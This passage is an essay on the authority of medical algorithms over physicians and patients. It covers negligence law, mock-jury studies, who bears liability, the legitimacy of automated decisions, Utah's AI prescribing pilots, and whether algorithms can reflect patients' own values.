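Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use a test called meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. The test applies to the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules, and it requires more than giving a person the opportunity to intervene. The **tracking condition** requires the arrangement's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to change when those reasons change. The **tracing condition** requires at least one person in the arrangement to understand what the technology can do and to be aware of their moral responsibility for its behaviour.

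If the man says that his mole bled last week, and the practice has no way to let this affect whether he is discharged, the arrangement fails the tracking condition, however accurate the model is. It fails the tracing condition if everyone who could change the rule knows the model only from a sales brochure.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's main example is NarxCare, an American system that gives patients a risk score to guide opioid prescribing. Physicians may formally prescribe whatever they think best, but the paper cites Oliva's finding that a physician who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks legal liability and may even lose her authorisation to practise. A hospital discharged one woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining, because of a high score. Her records turned out to include her pet's medication. In another study the paper cites, 20 per cent of the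 patients flagged for apparently shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had cancer. NarxCare's scores are nominally advisory, but the threat of punishment makes them close to binding, and nobody has to justify them to the patients.

The tracking condition explains what went wrong for the woman with endometriosis, whose own account of her illness had no effect. It is less useful when the relevant people have conflicting reasons. A physician may want to refer a patient whom the health service wants to keep out of the queue, and an arrangement that responds to one will disappoint the other. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn against mistaking the reasons of the powerful for the relevant ones, but that warning doesn't settle whose reasons should prevail.

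They also insist that physicians must hold this control, because lawmakers can't account for what happens in a particular consultation. This argument is convincing for pain, which the patient has to describe, but less so for retinal screening in a practice where nobody can read the photographs. There, a specialist who runs the screening programme may understand the system's capabilities far better than the physician who receives its results.

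### When rejecting or following the algorithm is negligent

In England, a physician is not negligent merely because she was wrong. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, she has met the standard of care if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) asks how these tests apply when an algorithm is usually right.

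Berz argues that a physician who rejects an algorithm's output isn't negligent just because the algorithm has a better record than the average doctor, since it may not have a better record than she does. To prove negligence, a claimant would need evidence that the algorithm's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, and Berz thinks such evidence is rarely available.

This is stricter than Raz's normal justification thesis, which compares policies over many cases. If each override were blameless until someone proved that the algorithm was better in that very case, a physician who disagreed with a more accurate algorithm about 100 moles could override it in all 100. Berz replies to such arguments that the law is concerned with the particular patient, not the average, and that good averages can hide harm to minorities. The worry about minorities is sound, but a court could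 address it by checking error rates for each group.

Berz does think physicians can have a duty to follow an algorithm's output if three conditions hold. The system must be lawful and suitable for the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it, or its use must have become accepted professional practice. And the physician must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it produced the output. Even then, she may reject the output if she gives a clinical reason. Of the four roles, the algorithm's would be that of a default, and it would not have the final say.

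The last of these conditions is the most questionable. Berz suggests meeting it with tools such as heat maps, but these still leave the physician guessing what the model responded to. On Mishra's view, a court could do without this condition and instead ask whether the physician gave proper weight to the evidence about how reliable the system is.

Following the algorithm can also be negligent. Berz imagines a clinician who stops investigating because a tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE has recommended the tool, relying on it is reasonable at first sight, but it may not be if she used the tool outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it on patients like this one, or if she ignored other evidence of a tumour. When the stakes are very high and the output comes without a discernible rationale, she may have a duty to investigate further. This creates a problem for any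 hospital that forbids overrides. A physician who sees a suspicious border but discharges the man because the hospital requires it could be accused of the blind reliance that Berz describes.

A patient also needs evidence. Berz argues that if a hospital failed to keep records it had a duty to keep, a court may draw conclusions against it, as one did against an employer that had not taken the noise measurements the law required. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for IDx-DR, because a hospital could delete the log after six months, before the next screening at 12 months revealed a mistake.

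### What mock jurors punish

In the United States, lay jurors commonly decide whether a physician acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in all four versions. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

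In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
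|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the usual dose, as the AI recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the usual dose, against the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' ratings, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

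In 2020, American participants penalised a physician 1.22 points for overruling the AI to give the usual dose, but only 0.68 points for departing from the usual dose. They cared more about whether she had followed the AI than about whether she had followed custom. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held in 2023, but the penalty for overruling the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Among German physicians, the penalty for giving the usual dose against the AI's advice was 0.24 points, which could be due to chance.

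In the experiments, the patient always came to harm, so every physician who overruled the AI appeared to have rejected good advice. Participants may have been punishing physicians for choosing badly rather than for overruling a machine. No version of the experiment could let participants credit a physician for an override that saved the patient, because nobody sues over one.

A study of radiologists' liability found a larger effect. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the case didn't mention AI, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient. The share was nearly three quarters when an AI had found the bleed and half when the AI had missed it too. In that last case,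 telling participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan reduced the share to a third.

These results would give a cautious radiologist a reason to act on every alarm, including those she thinks are false, because overlooking a flagged bleed is much legally riskier for her than ordering a needless scan. An algorithm that discharges patients creates pressure against further action, since a physician who agreed with a mistaken "benign" can point out that the algorithm missed the melanoma too. The pressure doesn't depend on what is best for the patient in either case. Fear of a lawsuit may explain why a physician complies, but it gives the algorithm's output no more legitimate authority than any other threat would.

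Hospitals can change this pressure by changing how physicians work. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (AJMC, 2026) describes a later mock-jury study in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read of the scan than after a single read. A radiologist usually can't decide alone how many reads the schedule allows, which is another reason to consider who else may be responsible for an error.

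### Who pays and who explains

The developer is an obvious candidate because it designed the model and can correct an error for every practice that uses it. The company behind IDx-DR has publicly accepted liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. This protects general practitioners who can't check the readings and gives the company a financial reason to find its own mistakes. But a company that pays for missed disease and not for needless referrals also has a reason to lower the referral cut-off and send more people to specialists.

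Accepting liability doesn't oblige the company to explain anything. Under strict liability, as Mishra describes it, the injured person need not show that anyone behaved unreasonably, so the developer's reasons may never come up. The patient might not even be paid under strict liability for defective products, because the developer of a system that is expected to detect only 87 per cent of cases can argue that a missed case is no sign of a defect. If the patient instead claims negligence, a court has to examine how the developer designed and tested the model, and someone from the company has to defend those choices.

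A hospital is better placed to give reasons, because it decided that the output should bind its physicians, sets their workload, and holds the patient's records. Berz notes that AI systems are not employees, so the hospital would not answer for the algorithm as it would for a careless nurse. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the system. That is harder to prove, but it is the most useful thing to argue about, because the hospital would have to say what it knew about the error rate and why it removed the physician's power to refer. However, many malpractice claims are settled, and a settlement may give the patient money without an explanation.

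Insurance spreads the cost of whichever liability the law imposes. An insurer might demand better monitoring before it covers a hospital, but it can pay a claim without justifying the decision that led to it. No-fault compensation removes even the need to find anyone at fault. Mishra notes that New Zealand and Sweden operate such schemes in place of medical negligence, and Berz suggests that they might suit defined areas of medicine where opacity makes it impractical to attribute harm. The man with the melanoma could then receive money without proving who had failed him. But if he received only money, the practice could treat the payment as a running cost and leave the rule unchanged.

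New Zealand has a separate Health and Disability Commissioner who investigates patients' complaints about their care, so a patient can seek compensation from one body and an explanation through another. A practice that makes an algorithm's output binding could offer something similar by naming a senior clinician who has access to the logs and the test results, can suspend the system, and must meet the patient and explain why the practice followed the output.

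## Who is entitled to put an algorithm in charge?

Suppose the practice names a clinician to answer for the mole algorithm, and the algorithm's record is excellent. The physician who wanted to refer her patient can still ask what gives the practice, or the company that sold it the software, the right to make the algorithm's output final. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund put this objection to people who claim power because of what they know: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer a right to rule from expertise.

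Estlund accepts that some people know better than others. He argues that a claim to authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people who agree that experts exist will still disagree about who the experts are. That argument is weaker for diagnosing moles than for politics, because biopsies show who was right. But even when everyone agrees on who the expert is, the expert still has to show a right to give orders.

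*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes a skilled investor whose friend spends impulsively. He would manage her money better than she does, but that does not entitle him to take over her accounts. Raz can answer this example because his independence condition plausibly protects people's choices about how to spend their own money. It doesn't protect a physician's verdict on a patient's mole, so the example doesn't show that the physician may ignore a better judge of moles.

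A closer comparison is a dermatologist from another hospital who correctly judges 960 moles in 1,000 and tells the physician to discharge her patient. She would be foolish to ignore him. If she knows how accurate he is, she may even owe it to her patient to follow the advice, but she doesn't owe it to the dermatologist. He can't cancel the referral or reprimand her for making it, because nobody has given him a position in the practice.

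### Lazar's three questions about power

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) asks what power is used for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. Having good ends addresses only the first question. To satisfy the second, the powerful must keep within set limits, treat like cases alike, and let people challenge their decisions and remove them from power for persistent misconduct. The third is whether they have the right to exercise the power at all, which he calls proper authority.

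Lazar's example of power without proper authority comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted to use smartphones to trace infected people's contacts. The apps depended on a Bluetooth system designed by Google and Apple, which chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. He objects that this choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies struck the right balance. A company that sets the cut-off for referring a mole at 5 in 100 makes a similar choice for every practice that buys its software, and the objection would apply even if that figure were sensible.

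Lazar also denies that using power wisely and by fair procedures is enough to give someone a right to it. He grants that doing so may create a strong claim to power, but holds that the wider political community must still license whoever exercises it.

According to Stone and Mittelstadt, writers on automated decisions have neglected the question of who is entitled to put an algorithm in charge. Many treat a system as legitimate if the public accepts it, or if it is accurate, fair, efficient or run by experts. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that those qualities describe how someone uses power but don't explain why that person should have it. By this standard, Holm's two requirements for referral decisions, accuracy and a fair distribution of errors, don't settle who may install the algorithm.

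Stone and Mittelstadt accept that using illegitimate power can be justified overall. Apartheid South Africa, for example, had no right to rule, but it was right to enforce its law against murder. They also think that already legitimate power needs no second authorisation. A practice that may set its own referral rules could therefore argue that adopting an algorithm is one more such rule. The argument fails if the software changes who holds the power or what kind of power it is. Partners who choose the referral cut-off themselves are using a power they already had, but if the vendor chooses it and keeps it secret, a new party is deciding who sees a dermatologist.

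### When patients can afford to ask less

Lazar partly exempts medicine from the need for explanations, provided there are trials, earned trust and shared interests. The same conditions plausibly also make it less urgent to ask who authorised a decision, just as few patients ask who approved the laboratory that tests their blood.

A patient may trust her physician because of the physician's training, licence and ten years of appointments. None of these is a reason to trust a company whose chatbot she is using for the first time. The company's interests may also differ from hers. A company that earns the same fee whatever the output has less reason to favour one answer than a company that sells the drug under consideration, or the appointment that follows if the chatbot refuses it. The conditions are most likely to hold when an institution with nothing to gain from a particular output has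 tested the system on its own patients and published the results.

### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

American law generally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The office's director, Zach Boyd, signed an agreement with the health technology company Doctronic in October 2025, and Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026.

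The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorise a pharmacist to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The state promises to take no action under its licensing rules against the company for these renewals, or against a clinician who is involved only as the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement also includes a disclaimer that the state does not endorse or approve the technology.

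The waiver permits Doctronic to act but doesn't give it authority over physicians. Suppose a family physician prescribes a blood thinner for six months with no refills because she wants to examine the patient before he takes any more. If the AI renews the prescription, her plan fails, although nobody has given her an order or a reason to think she was wrong. She is in a similar position to a physician whose booking software offers no referral form.

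The agreement limits this power by introducing it in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample. In every phase, the AI must pass difficult cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

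Physicians had little formal say in the arrangement. The Associated Press reported in July 2026, in a story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members then signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. The Associated Press dates the letter to March 2026, but the officials who replied dated it 20 April.

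Utah officials refused to suspend the pilot in their reply to the board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office had adopted many of their suggestions. They described the board as advisory and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting. Each side accused the other of bypassing proper procedure. The officials seem to have been right about the law, since the legislature gave them the power. But a medical board has had no chance to give advice if it learns about a new kind of prescriber from the newspapers.

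### What Doctronic claimed and what others checked

When the pilot began, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. The figure comes from a study in which the company's own scientists compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. By July nobody outside the company had reviewed the study, according to the Associated Press. The study also tested urgent care rather than prescription renewal. Diagnosing a sore throat requires different skills from noticing that someone who has taken a blood thinner for years now has a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals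 before the launch.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after the launch, mentions a third-party security test that found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had heard of no serious safety incidents, but had no robust evidence of benefit either. It also reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risk at worst.

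Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives figures from the first months. The AI proposed renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those proposals. In the other cases it asked for more information or a closer check, which the physicians thought justified 69 per cent of the time. For every 1,000 requests, these rates give the following numbers.

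| The AI's output | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Seek more information or checks (280) | 193 | 87 |

Boyd told the Associated Press that Doctronic had been overly cautious. The physicians found it too cautious in 87 cases per 1,000, but in another 65 they disagreed with its proposal to renew. Some of those disagreements may have involved trivial details. Still, if physicians sampled one renewal in ten in the final phase, they would see only six or seven of the 65, and only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

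In October 2026, Origo reported that physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

### Acne prescriptions and the 95 per cent threshold

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began offering Utah adults first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the app chooses among eight creams, gels and other topical medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, physicians check each prescription before the pharmacy gets it. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions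 each month.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95 per cent agreement with them and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who don't qualify for the drug and whom the app should pass to a physician immediately. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement on renewals would not meet the 95 per cent threshold.

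Agreement with physicians shows that an algorithm decides as they do, not that it decides better. Suppose a physician is right about 900 of 1,000 moles. A perfect algorithm would agree with her on only those 900, so it would fail a test that required 95 per cent agreement. An algorithm that copied her on 950 moles and was wrong about the other 50 would pass, though it would be right about only 850.

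More generally, if the two agree on 95 per cent of moles, the algorithm's accuracy is 0.90 + 0.05 × (2*q* − 1), where *q* is the share of disagreements in which the algorithm is right. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent. We can't work out *q* from the agreement rate. Someone would have to biopsy the disputed moles or, for acne, follow patients to see whose skin improves. Acne is also harder to judge because several treatments may be acceptable, and a reviewer who sees the app's choice first may approve a cream that she wouldn't have picked herself.

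The first stage is also small. Agreement on 95 of 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 89 to 98 per cent. The rule on hard stops is stricter, but its value depends on how many patients should trigger one. If only five of the first 100 should, an app that misses 20 per cent of hard stops would still catch all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Conformity may nevertheless be enough for what Nolla does. A dermatology visit costs $150 to $300, the app costs about $5 a month, and the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For someone who would otherwise see nobody, treatment that physicians would usually approve is a clear improvement. Doctronic can make a similar case in the many Utah counties short of primary care physicians. The argument supports using an algorithm where no physician is available, but not overruling one who has examined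 the patient. Raz's normal justification thesis would then require evidence that she would do better by complying, which an agreement threshold can't provide.

Nolla was also the first company to meet the licensing board before the state approved its pilot. As a result, a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The person judging the app's prescriptions therefore won't owe the position to the company, though the board has no veto. Doctronic's pilot would benefit from the same rule, since the state relies on Doctronic's monthly reports of how often its AI and the reviewing physicians agree.

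### Who could give authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt place most of their hope in democratic authorisation, because people with equal influence over a decision are not simply subject to someone else's power. This favours the legislature. Lazar wants a record that traces each exercise of power back to the public, and Utah can provide one: voters elected the legislators who created the office that signed a published agreement with Doctronic. However, the legislators voted only to let companies apply to test AI under relaxed rules, not on whether software should renew blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state intends to present the pilot's data to the legislators. They could then decide that question.

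A legislature can decide who may prescribe, but it is badly placed to judge whether a particular product works, which in the United States is the FDA's job. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought its permission. The executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Holland & Knight point out that Utah cannot waive federal law, so the state's permission does not settle whether Doctronic also needs the FDA's. Even FDA authorisation would not bind physicians, because it allows a company to sell a product without requiring physicians to use it.

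The licensing board knows more medicine than the legislature and more about ordinary practice than the software company, but its members also have an interest in the outcome. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI, told the Associated Press that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. That may explain why some physicians object, but it doesn't answer Smith's point that a patient's condition often changes within six months. Utah removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from Doctronic's list after people raised safety concerns, so at least some of the concerns had substance. The board could use a veto to put physicians' incomes ahead of patients' welfare, but it can't protect patients if nobody consults it. Nolla's arrangement, in which the board picks the reviewer, seems a sensible compromise.

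Only an institution that a physician belongs to can readily give her a duty to comply with an algorithm's decision. A hospital employs her and sets her procedures, and on Applbaum's theory she may be a member of the group agent that governs her. Doctronic has no such relationship with the family physician whose prescription it renews. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names Intermountain and University of Utah Health among the participants in the state's programme. If such a health system made an algorithm's output binding on its staff, it would have a much better claim to their obedience than a company acting under a waiver. It would still need legal permission, and it might give shorter queues a higher priority than its patients would.

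If Applbaum is right that the medical profession is not a group agent, the profession as a whole can't authorise anything, though its specialist societies can recommend a system. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest that people in one profession may share enough beliefs to settle disputes that would divide the general public. Dermatologists, for example, might well agree on how many needless biopsies are acceptable to catch one melanoma early. But the patients who get the scars and the melanomas may disagree with them.

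That leaves the patient's consent, which works well for acne, where an adult is choosing a low-risk treatment for her own face and can easily go elsewhere. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that consent must be informed and voluntary, and that the poorest people have the fewest alternatives. Someone who lives hours from the nearest physician and is about to run out of blood pressure tablets has little choice but to use the chatbot. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain, but it doesn't have to tell them how often physicians disagree with its proposals. A patient's consent also can't oblige a physician to carry out a treatment the physician thinks is harmful.

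### Giving the algorithm a licence

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state allows it and the FDA has authorised the product. Bressman thinks Utah has in effect granted a licence already, "whether or not we want to call it that".

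The best argument for a formal licence is that waivers are a poor substitute. Utah negotiates each waiver with a single company for a limited time, so other companies can't know in advance what standard they will have to meet. A licensing law could set the same entry requirements for everyone, define what each system may do, and name a body that can suspend it. Bressman compares the present situation with American medicine in the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national standards. He wants AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians, though he does not oppose it.

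John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, agrees about the standards but doubts that AI can meet them. Comparing software with physicians is also a problem, because an examination tests only a small part of what a physician needs to know. A board can assume that someone who passes it after years of supervised training also has ordinary good sense. An algorithm could pass the same examination and then fail to notice that two answers on a form contradict each other. Supervised practice is a better test, and Utah's phases somewhat resemble a medical residency, although 100 acne patients are far fewer than a resident treats.

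A physician who might lose her licence also has a strong reason to be careful, but that threat can't deter software, so any penalty has to fall on the company. Physicians keep their licences for decades, while an update can change an algorithm overnight. A legislature could deal with both problems by licensing a company to use one version of a system for one task, with a new review after each major change. That would be a reasonable law, but it would resemble the FDA's authorisation of a device much more than a medical licence.

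A licence would not settle Estlund's question either. When two licensed physicians disagree about a mole, neither can overrule the other unless the practice has given one of them a post with that power. A state licence would allow the mole algorithm to assess moles, but the practice would still have to justify letting the algorithm's output prevail over the physician's judgement.

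## Can an algorithm settle what matters to the patient?

Even when a hospital has every right to install an algorithm and excellent evidence that its predictions are accurate, the recommendation can be wrong for a patient who wants something different from what the developers assumed. Cancer of the larynx, or voice box, is a well-studied example. When the disease is advanced, surgeons can remove the larynx, but the patient loses her natural voice. Radiation usually preserves the voice, but fewer patients survive. *Speech and survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) put three-year survival after radiation at 30 to 40 per cent.

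### The same predictions, a different recommendation

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a teacher with this cancer will live eight more years on average after surgery and six after radiation. To turn these predictions into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much a year without her natural voice is worth compared with a year with it. If a year without it is worth *w* years with it, surgery is worth 8*w* and radiation 6, so surgery is better when *w* is above 0.75.

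| What matters to the patient | *w* | Surgery | Radiation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Surgery |
| Length of life more than her voice | 0.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 | Surgery |
| Her voice more than two extra years | 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 | Radiation |

The predictions are the same in every row. Better data might show that she would live 7.8 years after surgery and 6.5 after radiation, which would raise the threshold to about 0.83. But no survival data can show whether her own *w* is above the threshold.

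People differ a good deal on this question. McNeil and colleagues interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 executives, and calculated that about 20 per cent would choose radiation to keep their voices. Wise, Fried and colleagues objected in *Speech and Survival* that none of these volunteers had cancer. *Current Role of Total Laryngectomy in the Era of Organ Preservation* describes a study by Laccourreye and colleagues of 269 patients who did face the decision. Only 28.6 per cent refused to give up any chance of cure to keep the larynx, and the median loss patients would accept was 33 per cent. A developer who took *w* from McNeil's study would build a very different system from one who took it from Laccourreye's.

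Voice may not be the right outcome to weigh against survival. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, patients valued swallowing most, closely followed by lifespan, and gave their voices relatively little weight. *Chemoradiotherapy but Not Radiotherapy Alone for Larynx Preservation in T3* reports similar evidence. When treatment went well, people rated life with a larynx at 0.64 and life without one at 0.56, but when it went badly the ratings were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.32. An algorithm that predicted only survival and speech would leave out swallowing, which many patients care about more than speech, so developers make a value judgement when they choose which outcomes to predict.

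### McDougall's case against fixed values

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. It used clinical details from the patient's record, journals and textbooks, and training by oncologists at a New York cancer centre. It sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival. In the teacher's case, ranking by disease-free survival amounts to setting *w* at 1 for everybody.

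McDougall argues that such a system could bring back paternalism, in which doctors decided what was good for their patients, but with the computer now making that decision. The values behind the ranking aren't the patient's own, and nothing on the screen shows that the ranking depends on values at all, so she and her doctor may mistake it for a purely medical finding.

IBM suggested in its marketing that doctors would discuss the options with their patients, and the system did display evidence and side effects for each treatment. McDougall replies that a patient's values should drive the ranking, and that discussing them only after the system has produced a list gives the patient too small a part. This objection seems too strict when there are two options and the doctor explains both, since the teacher can say that she would rather keep her voice. It is stronger when the list is long and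 the doctor never gets to the amber treatments. If the hospital makes the top recommendation binding, the objection is decisive, because the teacher has no chance to correct the ranking.

McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which would take each patient's values as an input. Designers already have methods for building a community's shared values into software, but patients with the same disease can want different things. McDougall's precedent is an urban planning simulation that let people with opposed interests say what mattered to them and compare plans on that basis. A cancer system could likewise ask the teacher about speech, swallowing and lifespan before ranking treatments. It might even prompt a conversation about values that many doctors now skip.

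### Why a questionnaire may not be enough

McDougall wants AI to support shared decision-making. Some writers treat shared decision-making as an exchange in which the doctor supplies medical knowledge and the patient supplies values. Others, such as Brock, think the doctor should also help the patient examine those values.

A value-flexible system fits the first version better than the second. The teacher may have no settled *w* to enter, because she has never thought about living without her voice. She might give one answer on the day of her diagnosis and another after meeting someone who has learned to speak again without a larynx. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should be "fellow workers" in interpreting an algorithm's output, not just sources of preferences.

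*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022) derives four duties for doctors from the ideal. Doctors must understand how possible treatments relate to this patient's condition, have evidence they can trust, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and explain these clearly enough for the patient to deliberate with them. An opaque system can interfere with all four duties. The format of the output also matters, because a doctor needs to see "eight years" and "six years", not just "surgery", to tell the teacher how much time she would probably lose by keeping her voice.

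### Doctors and trials also choose for patients

Defenders of algorithms can fairly reply that medicine already works this way. Researchers choose the endpoints of clinical trials, such as disease-free survival, and a doctor who recommends whichever treatment did best in a trial adopts that endpoint, perhaps without noticing. Doctors also misjudge what their patients want. According to *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20 per cent of patients would accept a shorter life to preserve their voice or quality of life, but 46 per cent of health-care providers thought their patients would. A system that asked each patient could well be more accurate than those providers.

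This reply shows that the argument from values supports the patient's right to decide, not the physician's. If the teacher's answers imply a *w* of 0.6 and the system recommends radiation, a surgeon who would rather operate can't cite the teacher's values as a reason to overrule it. But the reply doesn't justify building fixed values into software. A surgeon can change the recommendation when a patient explains that she sings in a choir, whereas a system that ranks treatments only by survival would still give the same answer.

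### Predicting what a silent patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She depends on artificial nutrition and left no advance directive, a document recording which treatments she would want. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

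In such cases, many countries ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. An algorithm could help answer the question, but it can't establish the moral claim.

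Surrogates often misjudge what the patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a review of 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates tried to guess. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. The evidence on discussion is mixed, however, since *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study by Sulmasy in which surrogates who had talked with the patient were considerably more accurate.

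Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. The rule used no information about the individual, but it was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, while surrogates who knew the patient were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, though, and many described the prognosis only in words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide how the rule would treat them.

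The first predictor built with machine learning appeared only in 2025, in Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model on demographic data, another on data likely to be in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a model that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time.

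### Whose reasons does a prediction use?

Critics of the population-based predictors object that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what people of her age and education tend to want. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised predictor called the P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model on material such as the patient's emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors could then use this "digital psychological twin" to predict whether S would want tube feeding.

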